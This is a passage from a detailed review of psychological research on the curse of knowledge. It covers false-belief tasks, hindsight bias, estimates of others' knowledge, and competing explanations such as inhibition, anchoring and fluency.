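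Farrar and Ostojić's results are good evidence that ratings rise, but weaker evidence about why. The informed participants always knew that the ball was in the container standing in the old spot. Without a group who knew it was somewhere else, the experiments cannot test Birch and Bloom's claim about plausibility, or rule out that naming a container is enough to raise its rating.

### Measuring the bias in centimetres

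Another way to detect a partial bias is to remove the containers. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff, in *Measuring Beliefs in Centimeters* (2013), used a trough 152 centimetres long, filled with Styrofoam peanuts. In one story, Judy's dad buries a flower in a planter box and goes to find a shovel, and Judy moves the flower while he is away. Participants spend the next 45 seconds looking for Waldo in a picture book, so that they cannot keep their eyes on the spot. They then point to where Judy's dad will look. Any error towards the flower's new place counts as bias.

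People might also make this error because they have forgotten where the flower was first. In a second experiment, Sommerville and colleagues therefore added trials that simply asked where the character had put the object. The two hiding places were 36 centimetres apart, and these were the average errors toward the second one:

| Age group | Where will the character look? | Where did the character put it? |
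|---|---|---|
| 3-year-olds | 31.6 cm | 25.4 cm |
| 5-year-olds | 27.2 cm | 22.6 cm |
| Adults | 8.9 cm | 0.7 cm |

The adults remembered the first place almost perfectly, but their predictions fell about a quarter of the way towards the second. The children made much larger errors, but most of that error also appeared on the memory questions. The five-year-olds' errors did not differ significantly between the memory and prediction questions. The adult result comes from only 19 people. In the first experiment, a different group of adults saw another object buried in the second place. They showed the bias when the places were 36 centimetres apart but not at 15 centimetres.

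Later results with adults are mixed. Samuel, Legg and colleagues (2018), in *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self-other and memory-belief distinctions*, ran an online version with 153 adults. All of them answered questions about their own memory of the first hiding place and, depending on their group, about where a character remembered the object to be, believed it to be, or would look for it. Answers leaned slightly toward the second place on every kind of question, typically by about 2 percent of the trough's length, and did not lean significantly further when the question was about the character. The results clearly favoured no extra bias for the questions about the character's memory and actions, but were inconclusive for the question about belief.

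Samuel and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias that don't involve reasoning about other minds. People tend to misremember a point as closer to the middle of the region they mentally place it in, and they judge two points to be closer together when no barrier separates them. Either habit could shift answers toward the second hiding place, but they can't explain why some studies find more bias on belief questions than on memory questions. Samuel and colleagues counted about six comparisons in young adults that found this difference and four, including their own three, that did not.

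Averages can also hide differences between individuals. O'Connor and colleagues reanalyzed a 2021 sandbox study by Bernstein in which most adults answered roughly correctly, but some pointed close to where the object really was. When they removed everyone who had missed by 14 inches or more, the extra bias on belief questions shrank to about half an inch and was no longer significant. They think the large misses are ordinary mistakes. A belief question gives people more chances to make such mistakes than a memory question does, because they must remember whether the character saw the move and work out what follows. That may be right, but a complete curse of knowledge would also lead people to point to the object's real location, so removing those answers could remove the bias along with the mistakes.

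Haskaraca, Proft and colleagues found almost no egocentric bias in three online studies (*How robust are egocentric and altercentric interference effects in social cognition?*, 2023). The first is hard to interpret because 115 of the 356 people who started it quit, many of them apparently out of boredom. The later studies used animated videos instead of still pictures, and the bias did not appear in those either.

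### Does one's own knowledge get in the way?

Some theories hold that people always start from their own view of the world and have to correct it to reach someone else's. If so, the correction should be detectable even when the final answer is right. Adults do take longer to report a false belief than a true one, but O'Connor and colleagues explain why this is not enough to show an egocentric bias. After a story about a false belief, people are often also slower to say where the object really is, although they don't have to ignore anything to answer. Keeping track of two conflicting locations may slow down every answer. An egocentric bias should slow people down specifically when they report the false belief, and most of the studies that could have shown this did not.

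O'Connor and colleagues tracked computer mouse movements to test whether people's own knowledge interferes when they report a false belief. Participants watched a character who was right or wrong about where some keys were. They then answered "where does she think the keys are?" or "where are the keys currently hidden?" by moving the mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of two answers in the top corners. When people are tempted by a wrong answer, the mouse's path tends to bend toward it before reaching the right one. In three experiments, they found no sign in the paths, response times or number of errors that the keys' real location attracted people who were reporting a false belief.

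These experiments count against the idea that adults must always overcome their own knowledge to understand a false belief. They are weaker evidence against the small effect in the violin task. In a simple story, the question of what someone thinks has a definite answer, but participants in the violin task must partly guess where Vicki will look first. Their own knowledge may influence that guess without making it harder to see what she believes.

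### Children who don't know the answer

The evidence from children is stronger, and Birch and Bloom began there. In *Children Are Cursed*, their experiment with a puppet named Percy, younger children overestimated Percy's knowledge more than older children did. Birch (2005) predicted that if this bias contributes to young children's trouble with false beliefs, they should do better when they know less precisely where the object is.

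Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested the prediction with 230 children aged three to six. A researcher acted out four stories with stick figures and a picture of four boxes. In one, Sally put her ball in the purple box and went home, and Ryan hid it in a different box. In two of the stories, the children learned which box the object was now in. In the other two, the researcher said that nobody knew. Guessing at random among the four boxes would be right 25 percent of the time. The three-year-olds had an estimated 26 percent chance of passing when they knew where the object was and 58 percent when they did not. Older children passed 50 to 60 percent of the time in both cases.

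The children's mistakes also fit the curse of knowledge. When they answered wrongly in stories where they knew the object's location, they chose that location 80 percent of the time. Ghrear and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds can reason about false beliefs as well as five- and six-year-olds can.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. When children don't know where the ball is now, the purple box is the only one that the story connects with it. A child who doesn't understand that beliefs can be false will pass just by pointing to the ball's last known location. The experiment shows that telling three-year-olds where the ball is makes them much worse at the task, but not that those who weren't told passed by thinking about what Sally believed. An earlier study by Call and Tomasello also kept the object's location from children, and even four-year-olds struggled, although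 the task was very different and may have been difficult for other reasons.

Knowing the answer made no significant difference to the older children in Ghrear and colleagues' study. They may have outgrown the bias or kept a weaker form of it that rarely changes which box they choose. The second possibility led Birch and Bloom to ask adults for percentages.

### How strong is the pull on adults?

In the larger violin experiments and in Farrar and Ostojić's versions, knowledge of the object's location raised adults' ratings by roughly 5 to 12 points on average. That is a bias index of about 0.06 to 0.16, far below the 0.6 that Madarász gives for individual judgments in the 1989 earnings experiment. The violin story may make the problem too easy, since participants learn directly from the text that Vicki was outside when the violin moved. People make larger errors when they have to estimate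 for themselves how much others know.

The ratings did rise, but the curse of knowledge may not be the cause. A better test would include a version where Denise dusts the red container and then puts the violin somewhere else, so that participants read about the red container without believing the violin is in it. If they still rated it higher than the ignorance group did, the violin task would be measuring attention to a container rather than a failure to set knowledge aside.

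## How far do people overestimate what others know and understand?

Outside false-belief stories, people often have to imagine how things look to someone who lacks a fact they know, and they may not notice how much that fact has changed their own view. Hindsight experiments test this by telling people how something turned out and asking what they, or someone else, would have expected beforehand.

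### Guessing what others would have predicted

In the best-known experiments, published in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word description of an event with four possible outcomes. The events were the war between the British and the Gurkhas, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two cases from psychotherapy. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome to each group as the true one, so three of the four were misinformed. Everyone then divided 100 percent among the outcomes.

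Telling people that an outcome was true raised its rating in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 points on average. It also changed which details they considered relevant. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Traders who knew what Diamond Shamrock had earned showed a similar effect.

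Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about how strong they were, and may reasonably conclude that their victory was more likely than it had looked. The mistake is to think that the victory had looked that likely all along. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, but knowing it still raised their ratings by 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed the answers of students at other universities. Those who had read an outcome knew that these other students had not, but their guesses for that outcome were still 8.7 points higher than those of a control group who had read no outcome.

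The guesses about other students are the clearest test of the curse of knowledge, although the effect varied. Students who had been given an outcome to believe guessed higher than the control group for 14 of the 16 outcomes. Those who believed that the Gurkhas had won guessed that the others gave this outcome a 42.6 percent chance, compared with 24.5 percent in the control group. But those who believed that the war had ended in a stalemate without a peace settlement guessed slightly lower for that outcome than the control group did.

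It is hard to say whether 8.7 points is a lot. The four ratings add up to 100, so the average outcome starts at 25. If the informed judgment is that the outcome was certain, the bias index is 8.7/75, or about 0.12, which is close to the figure for the violin task. But hardly any of the students who knew the outcome thought it had been certain. They rated it only 10.8 points higher than uninformed students did, and 8.7 out of 10.8 would give an index of about 0.8. On this second reading, knowing the outcome changed the students' own view only modestly, but they attributed most of the change to people who had no reason to share it. (Both figures are rough, because the 10.8 and the 8.7 come from different students.)

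Attempts to repeat the 1975 results have had mixed success. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the study's entry in FORRT's replication atlas, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and a d of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant effect among 431 Brazilians, and a d of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. Their confidence interval for the pooled figure, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided and may contain a misprint. The third attempt, by Pinto in 2024, also failed, but the atlas quotes its result in nearly the same words as Seda and colleagues use, so the two may describe the same data. Chen's and Seda's teams both repeated the experiment in which people estimate how they themselves would have answered without knowing the outcome, so neither result is much evidence about how people judge what others know.

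The wider literature points to a real but modest effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17 and called it small. That correlation corresponds to a d of about 0.35, so the two estimates are close. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for "almanac" questions, such as how many books Agatha Christie wrote, than for other material. In many hindsight studies, however, people try to remember their own earlier answers, so these averages are only indirect evidence of how much people overestimate what others know.

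### From age 3 to 95

Almanac questions don't work well with small children, many of whom cannot handle large numbers. Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues (2011), in *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age*, wanted tasks that everyone could do, and gave the same three to 194 people. In one, a toy stood behind ten transparent sheets covered with black dots. The experimenter removed the sheets one at a time until the participant recognised the toy. Later, participants saw the toy first and then had to say when Ernie, who was their age and just as smart but had never played the game, would recognise it. A computer task worked the same way with blurred pictures that slowly became clear. In the third task, a conventional one, people gave numerical answers to questions and later tried to recall those answers.

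People of all ages thought that Ernie would recognise things sooner than they had. In the task with the sheets, three-year-olds expected him to do so 2.67 sheets earlier on average, four-year-olds 1.88 and five-year-olds 0.71. The bias then stayed much the same until about age 30, and was larger again among the 22 adults aged 61 to 95.

On the number questions, the youngest and oldest participants seemed to make different errors. Preschoolers tended to report the correct answer as their original answer. Older adults more often forgot their original answer and gave one closer to the correct answer. *Age differences in hindsight bias* (2019), a meta-analysis of nine studies with 734 adults, also found that older people remember fewer of their original answers and that the correct answer is more likely to distort their attempts to reconstruct the ones they forget.

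The picture tasks compare each participant's guess about Ernie with that participant's own performance, not with a guess about Ernie by someone who doesn't know what the object is. A participant who simply thinks other people are quicker would therefore appear to have the bias. Participants also always identified the objects themselves before judging for Ernie, although Bernstein and colleagues report similar results from earlier versions that used different objects or varied the order.

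The U-shaped pattern has held up in a larger sample. Bernstein (2021), in *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning*, repeated the task with the sheets and had complete results from 678 people aged 3 to 98. Of these, 664 also did the sandbox task, in which people point to where someone with a false belief will search. The correlation between errors on the two tasks was −0.004, but if a single weakness caused both, people who made large errors on one task should have made large errors on the other.

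Bernstein concluded that the two biases are unrelated. But each person's sandbox score came from only two false-belief stories and two memory questions, and a person's answers to the two stories agreed only loosely. Scores this noisy can hide a modest relationship. Even so, the result makes it risky to treat false-belief errors as a measure of how badly someone will misjudge what others know in general.

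### How many people know the answer?

Teachers, writers and doctors have to estimate how many people in their audience already know something. Nickerson, Baddeley and Freeman (1987), in *Are people estimates of what other people know influenced by what they themselves know*, found that people who know an answer give higher estimates of how many others know it than people who don't.

People's estimates of what others know can still be fairly good. *Accuracy and bias in estimates of others' knowledge* (1991) reports a study with 22 New York City landmarks. Participants saw each landmark's picture, name or both, and estimated what share of New Yorkers could identify it from the picture. They were good at telling which landmarks people would recognise, but their estimates leaned toward what they knew themselves. They were worse at estimating how much better long-term residents would do than newcomers.

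Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, tested how learning an answer changes people's estimates of how many others know it. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions. After each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. They went through all the questions three times. The true percentages came from a separate group of 100 students who had not been given the answers.

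| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the students answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Their average estimate for other students | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Overestimate, in percentage points | 9 | 11 | 12 |

The students' own scores more than doubled, but their estimates for others rose by only about four points. They did not assume that everyone else had learned the answers too. They also became slightly worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, with the correlation between their estimates and the true percentages falling from 0.55 to 0.49.

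The nine-point overestimate in the first round is weaker evidence for the curse than its later growth. Tullis and Feder counted an answer as correct only if the student spelled it correctly, which lowers the true percentages. A student estimating how many people "know" the name of a foreign capital is unlikely to subtract those who can't spell it. People who are unsure may also give answers near the middle of the scale, which is above the true average of 44 percent. Neither problem explains why the overestimate grew.

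In the second experiment, students saw the correct answers to only a random half of the questions. Their overestimates grew only for those questions, which links the increase to learning the answers and not just to seeing the questions again. But seeing the answers also made students better at judging which of these questions were hard. Someone who sees that the answer is an obscure name, for example, can guess that few people will know it.

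Tullis and Feder found a larger effect when they compared studied answers with unstudied ones. Before making any estimates, 352 students studied the answers to 30 of the 40 questions one to three times each, and did not see the answers to the other ten. They could then answer about a third of the unstudied questions and more than 80 percent of those they had studied three times. They also overestimated other students' knowledge considerably more on the questions they had studied three times than on the unstudied ones, although they knew that the others had not studied. The effect sizes were about 1, much larger than the 0.39 for hindsight bias, but Tullis and Feder divided the average change by how much that change varied from student to student. The figures for the violin task use the spread of the ratings themselves, so the two kinds of d are not comparable.

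### Tunes, sarcasm and the director

A speaker has to judge both what an audience knows and whether it will understand. The most popular demonstration of the curse of knowledge concerns the second judgment. In 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while listeners tried to name them. According to The Decision Lab's *Curse of Knowledge*, the tappers predicted that listeners would get half of the songs right, but the listeners got only three of 120, or 2.5 percent.

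These figures come from Newton's unpublished thesis and became famous through *Made to Stick*, a 2007 book by Chip and Dan Heath about why some ideas are memorable. The gap is too wide to be explained by which songs people happened to tap. If 2.5 percent stands for the uninformed judgment and 100 percent for the informed one, the bias index is about 0.49. But 2.5 percent is the listeners' actual success rate, not an uninformed person's prediction. Someone without the tune in their head might also have overestimated how much a rhythm alone conveys, and the quoted figures don't separate this from the effect of knowing the tune.

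Boaz Keysar, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, made that separation with written messages. In *The Illusory Transparency of Intention* (1994), readers learn that Mark ate at a restaurant his colleague June recommended and left her a note calling it marvellous. Some readers know the meal was good, and others know it was terrible. June doesn't know how the meal was, and the note is the same in both cases. Readers who knew the meal was terrible were more likely to think June would take the note as sarcastic. This is the same kind of mistake that Damen and colleagues found. Tullis and Feder also cite work by Keysar and Bly, who found that people who have learned what an unfamiliar idiom means tend to think its meaning would be clear to someone who hasn't.

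Readers of Mark's note are bystanders, but Keysar, Lin and Barr tested whether people make the same mistake when they have to act on what someone tells them. In the director task from *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (2003), two people sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves, and one, the director, tells the other, the participant, to move objects around. Before the game starts, the participant hides an object, such as a roll of tape, in a paper bag, and so knows that the director doesn't know what is in it. Later the director asks for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both can see. Participants often considered the bag, and some tried to move it, even when they believed that the director thought something else was inside.

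Keysar and colleagues concluded that adults can tell their own knowledge from another person's but don't reliably use this ability when they interpret what others say. The participants had hidden the object themselves, so they almost certainly knew the director had not seen it. Their mistake was failing to use that knowledge. In Bernstein's Ernie study, by contrast, people misjudged how much someone could make out.

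Researchers disagree about how much of the error comes from failing to consider what someone else knows. The hidden object often matched the director's words better than the intended one did. A roll of tape is a more obvious "tape" than a cassette, so participants had to resist the word's natural meaning as well as remember what the director could see. Paula Rubio-Fernández argued in *The director task* (2017) that people can also do well through selective attention alone, by ignoring the closed compartments without thinking about what the director believes. If so, some of the errors may be lapses of attention.

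*Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* (Apperly and colleagues, 2010), however, suggests that a distracting object is not the whole problem. Participants made more errors in the usual task, where they had to take account of a director, than in a version where a simple rule told them which compartments to ignore. On the other hand, Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus, in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference* (2008), found that listeners can use a speaker's perspective very quickly. Suppose there are two ducks and two boxes of different sizes, but the speaker can see only one of the boxes and so has no reason to call it "the big box". Listeners who heard "the big" began to look at the big duck before they heard the noun.

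These results seem compatible. Adults can take account of what a speaker sees, and do so early when no strong cue competes with it, but they make mistakes when an object hidden from the speaker fits the words better than a visible one. The director task is therefore good evidence that people sometimes fail to use their knowledge of another person's view. It does not give a general rate of failure, because the rate depends on how well the hidden object fits the words.

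### Experts and beginners

A tune or a hidden roll of tape is a single piece of information, whereas an expert has thousands and may no longer be able to list them. In Pamela Hinds's *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), people predicted how long beginners would take to complete a task with a mobile phone. Experts underestimated the time more than less experienced people did, and people with intermediate skill seemed to make the best predictions.

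Experts might differ from other people in ways other than experience. For instance, they may have learned quickly and so have no memory of struggling. Hinds therefore ran a second study that gave participants different amounts of experience, and those with more experience again made worse predictions. She also tried to improve the predictions by having some participants recall their own early attempts and giving others a list of the difficulties that beginners run into. The experts' predictions were resistant to both methods.

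Hinds's findings fit a broader pattern. Tullis and Feder cite studies across several subjects and age groups in which teachers overestimated what their students knew. These estimates are harder to interpret than the trivia results, because a teacher who expects too much may be projecting their own knowledge or may think a lesson went better than it did. People are also generally bad at predicting how long things will take, so Hinds's comparison between levels of experience is better evidence for the curse than the fact that experts' predictions were too low.

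### Private facts and common knowledge

These tasks differ in whether participants know that the other person lacks the information. Fischhoff told participants this in the instructions. Mark's readers know that June has not heard about the meal. Ghrear and colleagues describe another experiment in which children and adults saw a picture before a cover hid all but a small, often uninformative part of it. They then overestimated how likely a newcomer was to guess what it showed. In all these cases the extra information should not affect the answer, so any consistent shift toward it is an error.

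Trivia questions and landmarks differ from plainly private information because the other person may well know the answer. *The Projective Way of Knowing* calls the assumption that others know what one knows "a generally useful heuristic" that people often apply uncritically. Someone who recognises a building has some reason to think that others will too. If people who know an answer give higher estimates of others' knowledge than people who don't, the difference may be partly sensible inference and partly bias. One's own knowledge can therefore appear to influence these estimates more than it does when the information is plainly private.

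| Task | Does the other person lack the information? | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes (Fischhoff) | Yes, the instructions say so | Guesses by people who read no outcome | 8.7 points higher |
| Hidden toys (Bernstein and colleagues) | Yes, at the start | The participant's own earlier performance | 0.71 sheets sooner at age five |
| Trivia (Tullis and Feder) | Not necessarily, but they have not studied it | The share who really knew | 9 points too high, rising to 12 |
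| Tapping (The Decision Lab) | They know the song, but not which one it is | The share listeners really named | 50% predicted, 2.5% named |

People can misjudge how many others know something for reasons unrelated to the curse of knowledge, so comparing their estimates with the true number doesn't isolate the curse. In the picture experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, even students who didn't know what was changing expected too many classmates to spot it. Only the extra overestimate among students who did know can be attributed to their knowledge.

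Experimenters can avoid much of the problem by deciding at random who learns what. A student who knows an answer only because it came up in the experiment can't treat knowing it as a sign that the answer is widely known. Tullis and Feder's random halves come close to this ideal, though the answers themselves are a clue to how hard the questions are.

People also have a reason to correct for what they know when it is clearly private. Tullis and Feder point out that their students could easily trace their knowledge to the study trials a few minutes earlier. Outside the laboratory, people would first have to work out which parts of their knowledge are unusual. Tullis and Feder suspect that the students, too, would be more biased after a delay, once they had forgotten where they learned the answers, but they did not test this.

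## Why does the bias arise, and what reduces it?

The students in Tullis and Feder's experiments knew that they had learned the answers only minutes earlier and that the people they were judging had not, but their estimates still rose. Psychologists have three main explanations for this. Suppose you know that Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan and have to estimate how many of your neighbours know it too.

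Suppose you know that the capital of Kazakhstan is Astana, and you estimate how many of your neighbours know it too. On the inhibition account, you try to imagine not knowing the answer but cannot fully suppress it, so it still influences your estimate. On the anchoring account, you start from your own view, in which the answer is obvious, and lower your estimate because your neighbours may never have learned it. You stop when you reach a plausible figure, even if a lower one would be just as plausible. On the fluency account, "Astana" comes to mind at once only because you have met the name before, but you take this ease as a sign that the question is easy.

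| Account | What goes wrong | Bias should be larger when | Bias should be smaller when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | People cannot suppress what they know | They have weak self-control, as small children do | They have no answer to suppress |
| Anchoring | People stop correcting too soon | They are in a hurry | They have time and a reason to keep going |
| Fluency | People mistake ease for obviousness | The material is familiar | They notice why it feels easy |

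More than one account can be right. In their 2016 review, Ghrear and colleagues predicted that several mechanisms work together and that the importance of each depends on a person's age.

### Failing to suppress the answer

Inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a thought or an action, is weak in small children and tends to decline in old age. The inhibition account therefore fits the finding that hindsight bias is largest at these ages. It also fits an experiment by Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon, which Ghrear and colleagues describe. A girl called Emma puts an apple in a container, and a boy called Ethan takes it away while she is gone. After practising on two simple pointing questions, children aged two and a half could point to the place where Emma would wrongly expect to find the apple. When the children knew where the apple really was, they tended to point there instead. Setoh and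 colleagues concluded that toddlers can reason about false beliefs but cannot yet hold back the urge to point to the real location. We may learn little from this about adults, who have no such urge when they estimate a percentage.

Other findings suggest that inhibition is at most part of the explanation. Ghrear and colleagues found that three- to five-year-olds who showed more hindsight bias also made more errors on false-belief tasks, even after the researchers controlled for age, language and inhibitory control. If weak inhibition alone explained this link, most of it should have disappeared, though some could remain because no test measures inhibitory control perfectly. O'Connor and colleagues tracked adults' mouse movements and found no sign that people had to resist an object's real location to report a false belief about it.

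Tullis and Feder looked for failed inhibition in their trivia data. They measured how closely students' estimates followed their own performance, meaning whether they got a question right and how quickly. As students learn the answers, their own performance becomes a worse guide to what other people know. If they could not suppress their knowledge, they should have kept relying too heavily on their own performance, but their reliance on it fell faster than its usefulness did. This counts against failed inhibition as the reason why students got worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. Tullis and Feder say they cannot tell from their data why the estimates were too high overall.

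### Starting from one's own view

The main evidence for the anchoring account comes from five experiments in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004). In the first, 70 students read stories about a man called Tom and listened to answering machine messages he had left. In one story, Tom sees a comedian and then leaves his friend Steve a message saying that you have to see the man yourself to believe how hilarious he is. Some students read that Tom had loved the show and others that he had hated it, but all heard the same message. One group judged whether Tom was being sarcastic. The other judged whether Steve, who did not know what Tom thought of the show, would take the message as sarcastic.

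A score of 1 meant sarcastic and −1 meant sincere. When students judged what Tom meant, their average score was 0.61 for stories with a bad experience and −0.52 for those with a good one, a gap of 1.13. When they judged how the listener would take Tom's message, the averages were 0.34 and −0.27, a gap of 0.61. Since the listener hears the same words either way, this gap should have been zero. Dividing 0.61 by 1.13 gives a bias index of about 0.54. The students realised that the message would be less clear to the listener, but corrected only about half as much as they should have.

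Partial correction doesn't by itself show how people correct. If they do it step by step, less time should mean less correction. In the second experiment, 96 students judged similar messages, half of them with three seconds to answer. Hurried students expected listeners to hear sarcasm 66 percent of the time after a bad experience and 28 percent after a good one. For students who could take their time, the figures were 50 and 45 percent, which did not differ significantly. Hurried students also took longer to answer when they said a listener would disagree with their own reading (1,013 milliseconds) than when they said the listener would share it (820 milliseconds). The inhibition account predicts the same results if suppressing a thought takes time.

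The fifth experiment tested a prediction more specific to anchoring. If people stop at the first plausible figure, their estimates should fall at the edge of the plausible range nearest their own view. If they merely give their own knowledge too much weight, Epley and colleagues argue, their estimates should fall near the middle of the range, because the extra weight would shift the whole range too. Some of the 78 students estimated what percentage of readers would take an email from Tom as sincere, while others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible.

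| Tom's experience | Time | Single estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | No limit | 61% | 59–73% |
| Good | No limit | 78% | 64–78% |
| Bad | 3 seconds | 44% | 59–73% |
| Good | 3 seconds | 83% | 65–78% |

The unhurried estimates fell almost exactly at the edges of the range, as the anchoring account predicts. The hurried ones fell outside it, which Epley and colleagues explain by proposing that people in a hurry accept figures they would otherwise reject. This is the best evidence for anchoring in particular, but each group had only about 20 people, and the estimates and ranges came from different people.

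Another experiment relied on the finding that people accept ideas more readily while nodding than while shaking their heads. Fifty-three students listened to part of a Queen song played backwards. Most of those who knew to listen for "It's fun to smoke marijuana" heard it, and none of the others did. Informed students guessed that 55 percent of uninformed listeners would hear the phrase if they made the guess while nodding, and 44 percent if they made it while shaking their heads. Uninformed students guessed 16 percent while nodding and 28 percent while shaking their heads. Nodding seemed to keep both groups' guesses closer to their starting points, which for the uninformed students was presumably a low figure. But neither difference was statistically significant on its own, and the overall pattern was only barely significant, so this result adds little evidence.

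### Mistaking ease for obviousness

The fluency account is hard to test because the answers people know usually also feel familiar. Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017), in *A 'curse of knowledge' in the absence of knowledge?*, separated knowledge from familiarity in three experiments with 359 students. *Fluency misattribution and auditory hindsight bias* (Bernstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. Students saw obscure factual questions, and later estimated how many of their peers would know the answers to these and to new ones. They gave higher estimates for the questions they had seen before, even when they had never seen the answers.

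These students had no answer to suppress, so failed inhibition cannot explain the increase. Anchoring doesn't explain it easily either, since someone who doesn't know an answer should start from a low figure. Birch and colleagues concluded that mistaking ease for obviousness is enough to produce the curse of knowledge. "Curse of familiarity" might be a better name for what they found, since the students didn't know the answers. But the experiments show that familiarity alone can raise estimates, as knowledge does.

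Tullis and Feder's second experiment seems to conflict with this, since repetition did not significantly raise estimates for questions whose answers students never saw. Perhaps having to attempt each question reminded them how hard it was. Birch and colleagues' students also judged old questions alongside new ones, which could have made the familiar ones stand out.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the fluency account with sounds. Students first heard clearly spoken words, such as "leaf" and "muffin", up to six times each. They then heard muffled versions of these and other words, and estimated how many of their peers could identify them. Some students heard only the muffled version at this stage, and their estimates rose with the number of times they had heard the word before. Others heard the clear word again just before the muffled one, and their estimates did not depend on how often they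 had heard it earlier. Bernstein and colleagues infer that both kinds of exposure work by making the muffled word easier to hear, so earlier exposure adds nothing once the listener has just heard the word.

However, people who had heard a word several times were also better at identifying its muffled version, so they were more likely to know the answer. Unlike Birch and colleagues' experiments, these therefore do not separate the effect of ease from that of knowledge. The bias was also inconsistent. In the third experiment, students who heard the clear word first gave estimates no higher on average than those who heard only the muffled version.

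The evidence so far suggests that fluency can cause the bias. A stronger claim is that the bias requires fluency, so learning an unfamiliar answer should have no effect. Ghrear, Fung and colleagues (2020), in *Only Familiar Information is a "Curse"*, tested this in three experiments with 309 children aged four to seven. The children overestimated their peers' knowledge only when the answers they had learned were familiar. Ghrear (2021), in *The nature, development and implications of the 'curse of knowledge' in childhood*, takes this as evidence that fluency is necessary. But an answer's unfamiliarity is also a good reason to think that few other children know it. Children may have had the bias in both cases and corrected for it when the answer was obviously obscure.

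Haddock's *Fluency misattribution and the curse of knowledge bias in children* found that repetition raised children's estimates of what their peers knew, but the size of this effect was unrelated to how strongly each child showed the curse of knowledge. If fluency were the main cause, the children most affected by repetition should also have shown the strongest bias. The scores may have been too noisy to reveal such a link, or fluency may be only one of several causes.

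### Simulation or theory?

The psychologists' accounts bear on a dispute in the philosophy of mind about how we understand other people. Alvin Goldman defends simulation theory, which holds that we use our own mind as a model of theirs. To predict a chess opponent's next move, you imagine having her goals and beliefs, decide what you would do, and expect her to do the same. You can do this without knowing how decision-making works, but you have to keep out any beliefs she doesn't share. If you have set a trap that she hasn't noticed, and your knowledge of it slips into the simulation, you will wrongly expect her to avoid it. In *Simulating Minds* (2006), Goldman calls this a failure of quarantine, and he counts the curse of knowledge as evidence for simulation.

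The rival view, theory-theory, holds that we predict people by applying general beliefs about how minds work, such as that people who see something usually know about it. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued that mistaken predictions are a problem for simulation. If I use my own mind to predict yours, my prediction should reproduce any quirks our minds share, but often it doesn't. People value an object more once they own it, but Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein found in *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange* (2001) that non-owners fail to foresee this, and so make poor choices when they deal with owners. A theory of minds that leaves out the effect of ownership would produce this mistake.

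Simulation theorists can reply that the simulation ran on the wrong inputs, because imagining that you own a mug does not make you attached to it. The social psychologist Van Boven describes a process of this kind, in which people first estimate how they would react in the other person's situation and then adjust for differences between themselves and that person. If the first estimate is wrong, the prediction will be too. But unless simulation theorists can say in advance which mistakes to expect, they can explain almost any mistake by blaming the inputs or a failure to quarantine one's own knowledge.

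Rebecca Saxe pressed this objection in *Against Simulation* (2005). One of her examples, from an experiment by Ted Ruffman, shows the opposite mistake to the curse of knowledge. A child knows that a hidden sweet is green. Another person knows only that it came from a dish of red and green sweets, and so has no reason to favour either colour. Asked what colour this person thinks the sweet is, children tend to say red. They seem to follow a rule that people who don't know something get it wrong. If they were attributing their own knowledge to the other person, they would say green.

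Theory-theorists can also explain the curse of knowledge, so it does not settle their dispute with simulation theorists. In their 2003 book *Mindreading*, which combines both approaches, Nichols and Stich propose that we attribute our own beliefs to other people by default and then correct for differences. That would produce the bias without any simulation.

A failure of quarantine, in which people's own knowledge leaks into their simulation of another mind, can explain why children overestimated the puppet Percy's knowledge when they knew what was inside the toys, and why they made no matching error when they had no knowledge to leak. But it doesn't explain how children who had not seen inside a toy could tell that Percy knew what was there. They couldn't have simulated knowledge they did not have, so they probably used a rule that looking leads to knowing. Quarantine failure also has trouble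 explaining the effect of familiar questions, because a student who never saw the answer has no belief about it to leak. The student seems to infer from the ease of the question that other people know the answer, which is closer to applying a mistaken theory. These results suggest that people use rules about minds at least some of the time, but they don't show how often people also simulate.

### Warnings, time and money

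A successful remedy can also help show which account is right. The simplest is to warn people about the bias, but Tullis and Feder cite a study by Pohl and Hell in which an explicit warning made no difference. A more specific reminder can work. People who have seen a clear picture of a face tend to overestimate how easy a blurred version is to recognise. Bernstein and colleagues cite experiments in which this bias disappeared when the task made the influence of the clear picture obvious. The contrast fits the fluency account best. People can't tell from a general warning which of their judgments come too easily, but the altered task showed them where the ease came from. On the inhibition account, knowing why an answer comes to mind should not make it much easier to suppress.

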